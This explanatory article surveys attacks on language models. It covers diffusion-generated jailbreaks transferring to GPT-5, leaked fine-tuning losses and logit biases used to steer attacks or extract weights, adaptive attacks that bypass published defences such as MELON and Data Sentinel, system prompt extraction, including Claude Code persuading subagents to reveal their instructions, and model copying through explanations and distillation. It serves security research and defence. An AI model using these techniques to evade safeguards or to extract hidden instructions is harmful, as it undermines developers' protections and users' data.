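Ordinary language models write from left to right, which makes it easy to get an answer to a given prompt but hard to get a prompt for a given answer. A diffusion language model starts with masked tokens and fills them in over many steps, in any order. *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (2025) describes an attack in which the attacker fixes the answer and has the diffusion model fill in a prompt that might have led to it. The attacker needs no gradients, and no contact with the target model until the prompts are ready.

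The researchers tested prompts from LLaDA, an open diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, on OpenAI's GPT-5, set to minimal reasoning. With 100 prompts per request, they got at least one harmful answer to 53% of requests. Best-of-N, which randomly changes characters in a request, succeeded on 13%. GCG suffixes computed on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model succeeded on 4%, and another gradient attack on 1%.

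If each prompt has a probability α of success, the chance that at least one of N prompts succeeds is

P = 1 − (1 − α)^N.

If every request had been equally difficult, a 53% success rate after 100 tries would mean that each prompt had a 0.75% chance of working. So the diffusion model's prompts rarely work, but they take little compute to produce. The attacker still has to send them to GPT-5, which gives OpenAI a chance to notice.

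On open models, the diffusion attack beat GCG even though GCG had the target's gradients and the diffusion model had never had access to the target. The table shows the percentage of requests on which each attack succeeded against Llama 3 8B and three versions of it with extra safety training.

| Attack | Original | Latent adversarial training | Circuit breakers | MixAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, using the target's gradients | 70 | 20 | 8 | 1 |
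| Best-of-N, using outputs only | 100 | 6 | 77 | 2 |
| Diffusion, prepared without the target | 100 | 98 | 100 | 88 |

An attack counted as successful on a request if any attempt worked, which favours the diffusion attack because it had 2,000 attempts. But the extra safety training that stopped nearly all the GCG attacks gave much less protection against the diffusion attack's prompts, which resemble ordinary text. Filters that reject improbable token strings are unlikely to catch these prompts either. The researchers attribute the attack's transfer between models to overlapping training data, which gives separately built models the same weak regions. They suggest that developers train their models on prompts produced by the diffusion attack.

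### Open models as stand-ins and substitutes

A stand-in can be less capable than its target. LLaDA is a small model, and its prompts still worked on GPT-5. But more capable open models may make better stand-ins. Angell and colleagues found that similarity predicted transfer more closely among models with at least 14 billion parameters, and the diffusion attack worked better when the stand-in was trained on more data.

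Even if no attack transfers from open models to closed ones, someone who wants help with a task that closed models refuse can wait for an open model with the same ability, then remove its refusals. Keeping a model closed therefore protects against that person only until open models catch up.

### What the interface gives away

Closed models can also leak information through features intended for customers. Some developers let customers fine-tune a closed model on their own examples. The developer runs the training on its own servers and reports the training loss. For a single example, the loss measures how improbable the desired answer is under the model, which is the quantity GCG is designed to minimise.

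Labunets, Pandya and colleagues (2025), in *Fun-tuning*, used this feature to attack Google's Gemini models. Customers could choose the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes in response to each example. At a very low rate, the model stayed almost the same, so the reported loss described the existing model. The researchers submitted 1,000 variants of an attack as training examples, kept the one with the lowest loss and repeated this. Google's service returned the losses in shuffled order, but the researchers worked out the original order with 7–8% of positions wrong.

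They tried this on 40 prompt injections from a public test set.

| Model | Original injection | Search guided by random numbers | Search guided by the losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 42.5% | 61.3% | 82% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 27.5% | 43.8% | about 65% |

The middle column is a control in which the researchers ran the same search but replaced the losses with random numbers. The control improved on the original injections because some of the many variants worked by chance. Using the leaked losses added roughly another 20 percentage points. Each injection took 90 fine-tuning jobs and between 16 and 60 hours, but all of them together cost less than $10 because Google did not charge for fine-tuning at the time.

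Labunets and colleagues told Google about the problem in November 2024. In early April 2025, Google banned very low learning rates and required batches of at least four examples, so that customers could no longer match a loss to a single example. These limits also gave honest customers less control over their training. The researchers consider this trade-off hard to avoid, because developers need detailed feedback to fine-tune a model well and attackers can use the same feedback.

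An earlier leak exposed some of the weights themselves. In its last step, a language model multiplies a list of h internal numbers by a matrix W to get l scores, one for each token in its vocabulary. The vocabulary is much larger than h, so although a list of scores has l entries, it can vary in only h independent ways. If an outsider collects the scores for many random prompts, then after h of them each new list is a combination of earlier ones. The point at which this happens reveals h, the model's width. Carlini and colleagues then arranged the lists as the columns of a matrix Q and applied a standard factorisation, the singular value decomposition:

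Q = UΣVᵀ, with UΣ = WG.

This gives the final layer W, apart from an unknown h × h matrix G.

The researchers knew of no commercial interface that returned the full list of scores. But some returned the probabilities of the few most likely tokens and also let customers add a bias to any token's score. The researchers could add a large bias to push a token into the visible list, then calculate its original score. In early 2024, with OpenAI's permission, they extracted the final layers of two small models, ada and babbage, for $4 and $12. OpenAI confirmed that the widths they had found, 1,024 and 2,048, were correct. The researchers estimated that the same attack on two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost $2,000 and $8,000, but did not carry it out. They saw no immediate practical use for a stolen final layer and no obvious way to extract the layers before it.

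Google and OpenAI changed their interfaces in response. In *Logit_bias does not work now*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer reports that from 3 March the bias still affected which token the model chose but no longer changed the reported probabilities. The customer had been using a large bias to see the probabilities of particular tokens, but could now see only those of the most likely ones. A user in another thread, *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, says the interface had begun returning 20 probabilities instead of five. Carlini and colleagues had warned that removing the bias setting would harm legitimate uses, such as forcing a model's output into a required format.

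The remaining probabilities still reveal a little about the model. Zhang, Rando and colleagues show in *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs* that 20 probabilities from a single request are enough to identify the number format a model uses for its scores. They found that GPT-4 used 32-bit numbers, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used a 16-bit format. A developer could hide this too by returning only text, but evaluators would then lose the token probabilities that Charnock and colleagues value.

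### Sending prompts until one works

Even an interface that returns only text lets an attacker see which prompts fail and adjust the next ones. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The original evaluations of most of these defences found attack success rates near zero, but they used fixed lists of known attacks or automated attacks that took no account of the defence. When Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence and set no tight limit on computation, their success rates were above 90% against most of the 12.

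Most of these attacks did not use gradients. In one method, a language model proposes a prompt, receives the target's answer and a score, and tries again, up to five times in a session. Further training reinforces whatever worked. In another, a language model rewrites the most promising prompts from earlier rounds. Nasr and colleagues also held a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants together succeeded on every one.

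Some of the attacks used more than the target's text. Four of the defences were detectors, separate programs that try to recognise malicious input, and the automated search received each detector's confidence score as well as its verdict. The search succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them, including Google's proprietary Model Armor, and 71% of the time against the fourth, PIGuard. A company could probably slow the search by withholding the confidence score.

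Conversations give attackers another way to adapt. In *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025) tested eight open-weight models using only prompts, not the weights. Single prompts succeeded 13% of the time on average, while conversations over several turns succeeded 64% of the time. The multi-turn rate ranged from 26% for Google's Gemma-3-1B-IT to 93% for Mistral Large-2. The researchers work for Cisco, which sells the testing product they used. They tested the models without the filters that a closed service might add.

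### What secrecy is worth

An attacker who often succeeds with queries alone might succeed more often with more information, so a high success rate from queries doesn't show that secrecy is worthless. To measure the value of secrecy, researchers have to attack the same target with different amounts of information or access. The table gives success rates from four such comparisons.

| Target | With less | With more |
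|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Pro (Labunets and colleagues) | Random numbers: 61% | Training losses: 82% |
| Llama 3.3 70B protected by MELON (Nasr and colleagues) | Defence unknown: 76% | Defence known: 95% |
| A model protected by RPO (Nasr and colleagues) | Outputs only: 98% | Gradients: 96% |
| Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers (*Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM*) | Best-of-N: 77% | GCG: 8% |

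MELON protects an agent that uses tools, such as email, by running it a second time with the user's request replaced by a neutral one. If the agent still takes the same actions, MELON treats them as the result of instructions planted in the material the agent reads. An attacker who knows this can write instructions that take effect only in the first run. RPO is a protective addition to the prompt that its designers found by automated search.

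The first two comparisons are the most informative because the method of attack stayed largely the same and only the attacker's information changed. In both, withholding the information lowered the attack success rate by about 20 percentage points. That is a real benefit, but attacks without the information still succeeded more than half the time.

In the other two comparisons, the attacker with more access did worse only because the gradient attack was the weaker method, as GCG was weaker than templates in Ehghaghi and colleagues' tests. Someone with the weights can use either kind of attack, so these figures show that current gradient attacks add little to a good attack through the chat window.

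The four comparisons leave out prefilling and editing the weights, where having a copy of the model makes the most difference. A closed model's developer can prevent both, keep its filters switched on and fix a leak for every customer at once, as Google did. The developer has these advantages because it runs the model, so it would keep them even if it published a full description of how the model works.

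### A rule from cryptography

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs published an article on military ciphers that set out what is now called Kerckhoffs's principle, the principle that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Many people have to know a cipher's design to use it, so the design will probably leak, and replacing it is slow. A key is short, and its users can change it whenever they suspect someone has learned it.

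Nasr and colleagues apply the principle to AI. They assume that attackers know how a defence works and have plenty of computing power, so that their tests measure the strength of the defence and not the attacker's ignorance. The results for MELON support this approach. A developer who tested it only against attackers unfamiliar with its design would have measured an attack success rate of 76%, but the rate would have been 95% for attackers who had read the published paper. Transfer also supports the approach, because an attacker can learn a good deal about a closed model's weaknesses from an open one.

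The principle is harder to apply to the model itself, because a model has no key. The weights are the closest equivalent, since they are secret and determine how the model behaves, but retraining a model takes far longer than changing a password. Retraining also may not make what an attacker has learned useless, as replacing a key does. If separately trained models share weaknesses because they learned from similar data, many of the same prompts may still work on the retrained model.

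Adding a secret key doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. Data Sentinel, another of the 12 defences, uses a secret word as its key. It asks a model to repeat the word while ignoring the text under inspection, and treats the text as an attack if the model fails. Nasr and colleagues got past it every time without having to learn the word, by writing text that redefined the task but still let the model repeat the word. The secret word therefore didn't protect the model the way a cipher's key protects a message, which nobody can practically read without the key.

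A single guess at a 128-bit key has a one in 2^128 chance of being right, so even an enormous number of guesses would almost certainly fail. By contrast, the diffusion attack on GPT-5, a closed model, succeeded on more than half of requests with only 100 prompts for each. Nasr and colleagues distinguish between a defence that would take more computation to break than anyone has and one that can be broken in a day on a cluster of graphics processors.

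If no available defence would survive full disclosure, a developer may reasonably keep the details private to make attacks slower and less successful. The defence MELON stopped 24% of the attacks against it when its design was hidden, compared with 5% when it was known. But a developer can't count on that difference lasting, and secrecy gives outsiders less chance to find the flaw before attackers do.

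A developer can accept Kerckhoffs's principle as a standard for testing without publishing the model's weights. Publishing a cipher's design doesn't reveal the messages it protects, because the design doesn't contain them. But a model's weights contain both the dangerous knowledge and the training that makes the model refuse to share it, so publishing the weights gives away the knowledge that the safeguards were protecting.

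Angell and colleagues favour putting more protection outside the model, in separate classifiers that check what it produces. Attackers can learn to get past these too, as they did with the four detectors. But a developer can replace a classifier without retraining the main model, so the classifier is the closest thing a closed service has to a key that can be changed.

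## How are hidden prompts extracted, and what does an attacker gain?

Many companies build chatbots on another developer's model, so the system prompt may be most of what they have added. The chat window doesn't show the prompt, but users can often get the model to output it. In February 2023, shortly after Microsoft launched Bing Chat, Stanford student Kevin Liu got it to print its initial instructions. The instructions included the assistant's internal codename, Sydney, and a rule against revealing it (chichi0513, *Day 10｜Hidden Context Exposure*, 2026).

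### Why a model can repeat its instructions

For each reply, the application combines the system prompt, the user's message and any retrieved documents or tool descriptions into one request. Labels mark the parts, and developers train models to give the system prompt priority, but the model has to process all of the text to use it. Eric (2026) points out in *Hidden Context Exposure* that "hidden" describes only what the product shows the user. Any text in the request can end up in the answer. An instruction to keep the prompt secret is only more text in the same request, and it competes with whatever the user asks for. It doesn't check the user's permissions, as ordinary software can before it fetches a record.

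Models may refuse a direct request for their hidden prompt but comply with the same request in another form. *Automated Framework to Evaluate and Harden LLM System Instructions against Encoding Attacks* (Sahu, Samanta and Soosahabi, 2026) tested this on 46 system prompts containing made-up secrets, chosen from 80 because all four test models protected them against direct requests. When the researchers presented the request as a task of formatting the prompt as structured data, the success rate was often above 90%. Simple letter codes worked less well, which suggests that the models treated the request as harmless reformatting and didn't just fail to recognise disguised words. The four models were small or already old, and the researchers counted partial and paraphrased leaks as successes.

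A similar approach worked on a commercial product in late 2026. *I'll Have a Raw JSON, Please* (El Yadini, 2026) describes an authorised test of a company's customer support assistant. The assistant refused every direct question about itself, but when the tester asked for raw structured data instead of prose, it revealed its tool calls, internal documents and the output of its safety classifier. It never revealed its system prompt. El Yadini concludes that only filtering the output reliably fixes this, because whether an instruction in the prompt works depends on how the question is worded.

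### Copying, reconstructing and inferring

In verbatim extraction, the model outputs the prompt itself. In *System Prompt Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, Das, Amini and Wu (2025) obtained near-copies of up to 99% of short prompts and 87% of longer ones from GPT-4 when the prompts contained no defence.

An attacker can also reconstruct a prompt from a system's ordinary answers, usually by having a second model guess what instructions would produce them. The system doesn't have to repeat its instructions, so a filter that searches for the prompt's wording finds nothing. But the guesses can be poor. In *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested two reconstruction methods on GPT-4o with 150 prompts. The methods recovered 0.3% and 5% of the prompts' key terms, such as tool names and rules.

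The researchers' own method, ExtraHerO, recovered 31%. It starts with a template of the sections that system prompts usually have, then writes each question to fill the sections that are still empty. In one example, the target was a warehouse bot told to check stock and, if there were fewer than 10 units, to forecast demand and perhaps reorder. ExtraHerO recovered the tools, the threshold and the order of steps, but it also added duties that weren't in the original, such as considering suppliers' reliability. These inventions don't lower the score, because the measure counts only what an attack recovers.

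Prompts are harder to extract when they are long or when the agent shows users only its actions. On six agents that operate phones, browsers or computers, most older methods recovered almost none of the prompts' key terms. ExtraHerO recovered between 4% and 77% of them.

A system's behaviour can reveal a rule in its prompt even if the text never leaks. chichi0513 gives the example of a customer service bot that must pass refund requests above 10,000 to a human. Someone could find that limit by requesting refunds of different sizes. Protecting the text can't prevent this, because the rule has to affect what the bot does.

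### A survey of 1,200 applications

*Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest measurement of leaks in commercial products. The researchers chose 200 applications, with a mix of popularity, function and category, from each of six platforms: OpenAI's GPT Store, Quora's Poe, ByteDance's Coze, and the agent platforms of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. They tested each application with attack prompts from public security collections, repeating each prompt ten times.

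The researchers had no copies of the real prompts, so they asked developers to confirm the leaks when they could find contact details. Otherwise, they counted a leak only if the same content appeared in at least seven of the ten repetitions and two researchers independently agreed that it was a leak. This is weaker evidence than a developer's confirmation, because a model could generate similar false instructions each time.

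By these standards, 1,064 of the 1,200 applications leaked. The rate ranged from 81% to 93.5% across platforms, but the paper doesn't identify which platform had which rate. The table shows what the leaked prompts contained.

| Content | Share of leaking applications |
|---|---|
| Task instructions and rules | 100% |
| Workflow details, such as tool names and parameters | 5.1% |
| Material from a knowledge base | 4.7% |
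| The developer's personal details | 2.9% |
| Access secrets, such as API keys | 1.6% |
| Internal rules for resisting attacks | 0.8% |

About 52% of the leaking applications (about 553) had instructions not to reveal the prompt. That percentage alone doesn't measure how well the instructions work, because they may have been more common among the applications that didn't leak. But at least 80% of the applications with such instructions leaked anyway, even assuming that all 136 applications that didn't leak had them.

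All six platforms acknowledged the researchers' reports, and Alibaba and Baidu classified the leaks as medium-severity vulnerabilities. The researchers also contacted 368 developers, many of whom were surprised that users could obtain their prompts.

### Attention drift

Yang and colleagues then investigated why defensive instructions fail. When a language model produces a token, it gives each earlier token a score and converts the scores into shares of attention, which determine how much each earlier token influences the result. The conversion uses the same kind of exponential formula that turns logits into probabilities, so a token whose score is 1 point higher than another's gets 2.7 times as much attention.

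The researchers compared the average attention on the defensive instruction, A_def, with the average on the attacker's message, A_adv, using the ratio

A_def / (A_def + A_adv).

Yang and colleagues tested three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, running 200,000 combinations of system prompt, defensive instruction and attack on each. In successful attacks, the model's attention tended to shift from the system prompt towards the attacker's message, starting with the first token of the answer, which the researchers call "attention drift". The system prompt and the attacker's message look similar early in the calculation. A gap then appears in their attention scores, probably because the attacker's message is closer in meaning to the answer the model is about to give, and the exponential applied to the scores widens it.

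This mechanism is plausible, but the comparison shows only that low attention to the defence is correlated with leaks. Low attention could also indicate that the model is already about to comply for some other reason.

### Protection and usability

To test the idea, the researchers built a defence called AREA. It adds a soft prompt, made of optimised embeddings instead of words, after the defensive instruction so that the model pays more attention to that instruction. The table compares AREA with other defences on Llama-3.1-8B. A language model scored each result from 1 to 10. A good defence scores low on leakage and high in the other two columns.

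| Defence | Leakage | Answer quality | Similarity to undefended behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive instruction | 6.1 | 7.6 | 7.3 |
| Fake prompt as a decoy | 6.2 | 7.2 | 6.6 |
| PromptKeeper | 5.9 | 5.6 | 5.8 |
| PromptObfuscation | 1.1 | 5.3 | 5.2 |
| SysVec | 1.1 | 4.4 | 5.6 |
| AREA | 1.4 | 7.1 | 6.9 |

PromptKeeper uses statistics to detect answers that contain the prompt. It stopped more leaks on the other two models, but it also blocked or spoiled many legitimate answers. PromptObfuscation and SysVec replace the text of the prompt with optimised numbers, which leaves little to copy but loses some of the original instructions. AREA keeps the text, so it preserves most of the application's usual behaviour.

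AREA's success doesn't prove the theory of attention drift, since the researchers also optimised the soft prompt to make the model give a fixed refusal when attacked. They also tested attacks designed with knowledge of AREA. Leakage stayed low in most of these tests but rose considerably when they chose the best attack by comparing each attack's output with the real prompt. That test is a worst case, because a real attacker couldn't make that comparison.

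*ProxyPrompt* (Zhuang, Nicolae and colleagues, 2026) also replaces the prompt, using a proxy that keeps the application working but gives an attacker nothing usable. The paper reports that this protected 94.7% of 264 combinations of model and prompt, compared with 42.8% for the next-best defence. Defences that use optimised numbers need access to the model's embeddings, so a company that rents a model through a text interface can't install one unless the platform offers it.

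Such a company can still add a defensive instruction, but how well these work varies widely. In tests by Das and colleagues, an instruction stopped all three of their attacks on GPT-4.1, but the attacks still succeeded 65–75% of the time on Gemma-2. The exact figures need some caution because the paper gives the same success rate for all three attacks in every test of this defence. Output filters worked better on Gemma-2, but the ones tested looked for passages copied from the prompt, so they would probably miss a translation or a paraphrase.

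### Agents that extract prompts

An attacker can use an AI agent to extract hidden prompts. In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) first asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for its own instructions and those of the subagents it delegates tasks to. Claude Code gave its own immediately. The subagents refused at first, but gave theirs after the researchers told Claude Code to persuade them.

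They then built a system in which an agent chooses among 28 tactics, half of them single messages and half spread over a conversation. It picks the tactic s with the highest value of

r_s + c√(ln N / n_s),

where r_s is the tactic's success rate so far, n_s the number of times the agent has tried it, N the total number of attempts and c = √2. The second term favours tactics the agent has rarely tried. After ten attempts, it adds 2.1 for a tactic used once and 1.0 for one used five times. Most targets didn't require much of a search, as about 85% gave a usable answer on the first attempt.

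Zheng and colleagues report success on all 41 models they tested, including GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5, but this result depends on how they defined success. They usually had no original prompt to compare with, so they measured how similar a model's answers were when they repeated a tactic and when they switched to another. They counted an average similarity of at least 0.7 as success. The success rate would have been 73% with a threshold of 0.8 and 46% with 0.85.

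The researchers checked their extractions against real prompts for two systems. The text extracted from xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast had a similarity of 0.89 to the prompt xAI had published. The text extracted from Claude Code had a similarity of 0.94 to prompts that others had taken from the program's installation package. These results are good, but people could already obtain both systems' prompts.

The evidence for the other models is much weaker. The researchers classified only 2% of the extractions as verbatim, and 68% as containing little beyond the model's identity and general principles such as being helpful and avoiding harm. A model trained on those principles might describe them consistently even without a system prompt. Consistent answers can also be wrong. Eleven of the 41 models named the wrong developer, and six of those never named the right one. The researchers also used an interface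 for software developers, who usually supply the system prompt themselves, so some models may have had no hidden prompt to extract.

In a controlled test on four models with known prompts, they also found a correlation of 0.94 between consistency and similarity to the original prompt. But they had written those prompts from what the models said about themselves in the earlier experiment, so a model could score well by describing what it had learned in training. In the same test, a simple instruction not to share the prompt reduced similarity by only 6%, and a detailed list of the attacker's tactics reduced it by 18%.

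### A document from training

Some hidden text comes from a model's training rather than its prompt. In late November 2025, a user named Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to produce a long document about its intended character, values and priorities. Repeated attempts gave largely the same text. A few days later, Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's character at Anthropic, confirmed that the text was based on a real document that the company had trained the model on. She said the extracted versions were mostly faithful but not always accurate. Anthropic published a later version, which it calls Claude's constitution, in January 2026.

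The model could reproduce the document because training had stored much of it in the weights. Deleting the system prompt or replacing it with numbers, as some defences do, would not have removed it. A developer can change a prompt in minutes but would have to retrain the model to remove a document like this one. Weiss's repeated attempts agreed even though the document was not in a prompt, so consistency is a poor test of where a text comes from.

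### What the attacker gains

Attackers most often gain a copy of the application's instructions. If the application is little more than a prompt on a widely available model, someone with the prompt and access to the model can offer much the same service. Public collections of leaked prompts exist, and Li and colleagues used three of them in their tests. Applications that depend on private data or special tools are harder to clone. In Li and colleagues' tests on agents, most extracted prompts produced answers similar in meaning to the original's but failed to reproduce its actions.

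Stolen credentials can do more immediate damage. About 17 of the tested applications, or 1.6% of those that leaked, exposed access secrets. One was a popular travel planner whose developer had put the key for a paid map service in the prompt. Anyone who extracted the prompt could have used the service at the developer's expense. The developer cancelled the key after the researchers reported it, and the paper describes no actual theft.

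A leaked prompt may also help someone plan a further attack. Yang and colleagues cite two published vulnerabilities. In the coding agent Windsurf, an attacker could use what the prompt revealed about a web-reading tool to send out files containing secrets. In an email assistant, recorded as CVE-2024-5184, crafted messages could expose the system prompt and bypass limits on what the assistant did. Both flaws were documented in real products, but that doesn't mean criminals exploited them. In each case, the more serious fault was that the tool or assistant could do things it shouldn't have been able to.

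To measure how much a leaked prompt helps an attacker, Li and colleagues tried to make GPT-4o ignore its task and print a fixed phrase. This worked 13% of the time without a leaked prompt and 77% of the time with the one ExtraHerO had extracted. But the two attacks were also worded differently. With the new wording and a reconstruction that contained almost none of the real prompt's key terms, the attack still worked 41% of the time, so much of the improvement probably came from the wording. The rest may come from having a better copy of the prompt, but the researchers didn't test the new wording with an unrelated prompt. On one of the six agents, adding the extracted prompt made the attack less successful.

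Zheng and colleagues suggest that an attacker who learns the exceptions to a model's rules could pretend to meet them, for example by claiming an educational purpose. That is plausible, but their experiments measured extraction, not whether the extracted text made later jailbreaks easier. The tests of MELON are better evidence that defence rules are worth stealing, because attackers did better once they knew the defence. Such rules appeared in only 0.8% of the leaking applications.

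### Prompts that hold no secrets

Some security specialists advise developers to assume that users will see the prompt. SecureFlag, a company that trains programmers in security, recommends that hidden prompts contain no passwords or other sensitive data, and that no safeguard depend on their secrecy. This is Kerckhoffs's principle applied to prompts. In the travel planner, the developer could have kept the map key on a server that made the requests, so that the key never reached the model.

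OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, has also broadened its "System Prompt Leakage" category to cover all the hidden text an application gives a model, and renamed it "Hidden Context Exposure", according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*. The assistant that El Yadini tested would fit the new category, since it protected its prompt but leaked nearly everything else. The risk ranks eighth of ten, and prompt injection ranks first, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

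Removing secrets from the prompt works better for security than for trade secrets, because it doesn't protect the instructions themselves. A company whose product consists mainly of those instructions still has a reason to hide them.

Some developers publish their prompts. Anthropic has done so for its Claude apps since August 2024. xAI began in May 2025, after Grok started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The company blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt and said it would publish its prompts for public review. Hidden prompts can also affect what users learn about a service, as *WhatsApp's Hidden AI Instructions Told Chatbot Not to Mention Privacy Complaints* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports.

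It is difficult to measure whether publishing prompts leads to more attacks. Developers often change the model and its safeguards at about the same time as the prompt, so a rise or fall in attacks could have several causes. Unpublished prompts are also a poor comparison group, because many leak. For at least four in five applications on the platforms that Yang and colleagues tested, publication would have given a determined attacker little that they couldn't already extract. It would have helped ordinary users more, since they don't normally try to extract prompts.

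## What do explanations and visible reasoning give away?

Developers also release some information about their models on purpose. A bank that turns down a loan application may have to explain why, and a program can produce the explanation along with the decision. Many chatbots show some of their reasoning so that users can see where an answer came from. These explanations and displayed reasoning can also help someone copy the model or learn about the people whose data it has processed.

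### Copying a model from its explanations

One way to explain a decision is to give the gradient of the model's score with respect to each feature of the input, such as the applicant's income. Suppose the model is linear:

f(x) = w · x + b,

where x lists d features, w lists their weights and b is a constant. The gradient is w for every input, so a single explanation reveals all the weights. The score for the same input then gives the constant, since b = f(x) − w · x. An outsider who gets only scores has d + 1 unknown numbers to find and learns one equation per query, so she needs d + 1 queries. A linear model that reads images of 784 pixels would take 785 queries to copy without explanations and one with them.

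Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, extended this to neural networks with one hidden layer,

f(x) = Σ_i w_i max(A_i · x, 0),

where each of the h hidden units responds to some inputs and outputs zero for the rest. The gradient is the sum of w_i A_i over the units that respond, so it stays constant until a unit switches on or off. Their algorithm moves along a straight line through the space of inputs and finds each point where the gradient jumps. The jump equals that unit's weights, apart from a plus or minus sign that further queries settle. The number of queries grows roughly in proportion to h log h, however many features the model has. With outputs alone, it grows at least in proportion to d × h.

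Milli and colleagues trained a copy to match the target network's gradients as well as its outputs. Their copy of a small network that recognises handwritten digits reached 95% accuracy after 10 queries, compared with 1,000 without gradients. For VGG11 and ResNet-18, two larger networks that classify photographs, using gradients reduced the number of queries only about tenfold. Some explanation tools smooth the gradients to make them easier to read, but this made almost no difference to the copying.

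Other kinds of explanation can also help someone copy a model. A counterfactual explanation shows an applicant what would have changed the decision, for example an income $3,000 higher. This gives an outsider a point just across the boundary between approval and refusal, and enough such points trace out the boundary. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) reviews 25 studies of attacks that use explanations. In one, a copy built with 1,000 queries agreed with the original model about 93% of the time. In another, researchers recovered entire decision trees exactly. Offering an applicant several ways to change the decision gives her more options, but it also shows more of the boundary to anyone copying the model.

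A service that returns gradients but keeps its weights secret gives outsiders grey-box access, although researchers often call it black-box. Most of the studies in the review used tabular or image data, so they provide little direct evidence about language models.

### Learning about people from explanations

Explanations can reveal whether a particular person's record was in the training data. Being in the data may itself be sensitive, for example if the developer trained the model only on patients with one disease. Training tends to move the decision boundary away from the training examples, so small changes to those examples affect the output less. Shokri and colleagues used the resulting differences in gradients to tell which records the developer had used, in one of the studies that Oksuz and colleagues review.

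Such attacks vary greatly in how well they work. One used the distance between a record and its counterfactual to infer whether the record was in the training data. On one dataset, it correctly flagged 5.13% of training records while wrongly flagging 1% of other records, but on several other datasets it did little better than chance. Some of the stronger results are also partly due to better ways of querying the model. For example, one attack on image classifiers improved considerably on older methods even without explanations.

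An explanation can also reveal the input it explains. Shapley values, a popular kind of explanation, divide the difference between a person's score and the average score among the features. In a linear model, feature i gets

φ_i = w_i (x_i − m_i),

where m_i is the feature's average. Anyone who knows the weights and averages can rearrange this to x_i = m_i + φ_i / w_i. If each extra $1,000 of income adds 2 points, the average income is $40,000 and a customer's report attributes 30 points to income, then she earns $55,000.

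Researchers have shown that an approximate version of this attack works on commercial services from Google, Microsoft and IBM. They submitted their own data to learn how inputs relate to explanations, then used other people's explanation reports to estimate those people's inputs. A real attacker would first have to get those reports, perhaps through a data breach. But the victims' records need not have been in the training data, so training methods that protect the records used for training don't prevent this attack.

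Some defences work well against a particular attack. In one study, clipping, masking or adding noise to explanations reduced leaks about training data by 46.5–95% and made the explanations at most 3.3% less useful on average. In another, researchers altered the explanations to prevent copying, but the copier's accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. Withholding explanations doesn't always help either, because an attacker can sometimes compute similar ones on a stand-in model.

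### Why reasoning is useful to a copier

Chatbots don't normally return gradients, but a developer can train another model on their text alone. This process, called distillation, adjusts the weights of a "student" model to make the text of a "teacher" model more probable. That lowers the same kind of loss that GCG lowers by changing the prompt. Companies often distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions, and a competitor can distil them without permission.

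A student model trained only on the teacher's answer to a maths problem may have just a few tokens to learn from, and they show the result without the method. Reasoning can add thousands of tokens that show how to break the problem down, what to try and when to go back. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (2026) cites studies in which students improved substantially more on reasoning tasks when they learned from the reasoning as well as the answers. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) cites a model that outperformed OpenAI's o1-preview after fine-tuning on only tens of thousands of examples of reasoning.

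A copier can then improve the student with reinforcement learning, in which the student tries many problems and training reinforces whatever led to correct answers. This depends on the student sometimes being right. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) found in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that distillation made the student more likely to solve a problem at least once in many attempts, which gave reinforcement learning more correct answers to build on. Distillation followed by reinforcement learning produced better models than either method alone.

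### Distillation on a large scale

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported larger numbers and more companies. The table shows how many exchanges Anthropic attributed to each company.

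| Company | February report | September report |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | over 151 million, May–July |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May–July |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no figure |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | – | over 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | – | over 400,000, 20 days in March and April |

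Anthropic had already told US senators in June that Alibaba's Qwen lab used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). That period overlaps with the one in the table, so the two figures shouldn't be added together.

Several of the companies wanted Claude's reasoning. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek prompted Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. The result may not have matched Claude's original reasoning, but it could still serve as training data. Alibaba's prompts made Claude write its reasoning in the visible reply. Moonshot and DeepSeek exploited a feature that returns a coded reference to the hidden reasoning so that a later request can use it. They presented the reference in a new session and got Claude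 to turn it back into text.

Some of this copying also exposed the copiers' own customers. Anthropic found that Moonshot had forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days, passed off Claude's replies as those of its own Kimi model and saved at least some of the replies for training. The forwarded requests included live passwords and surveillance data.

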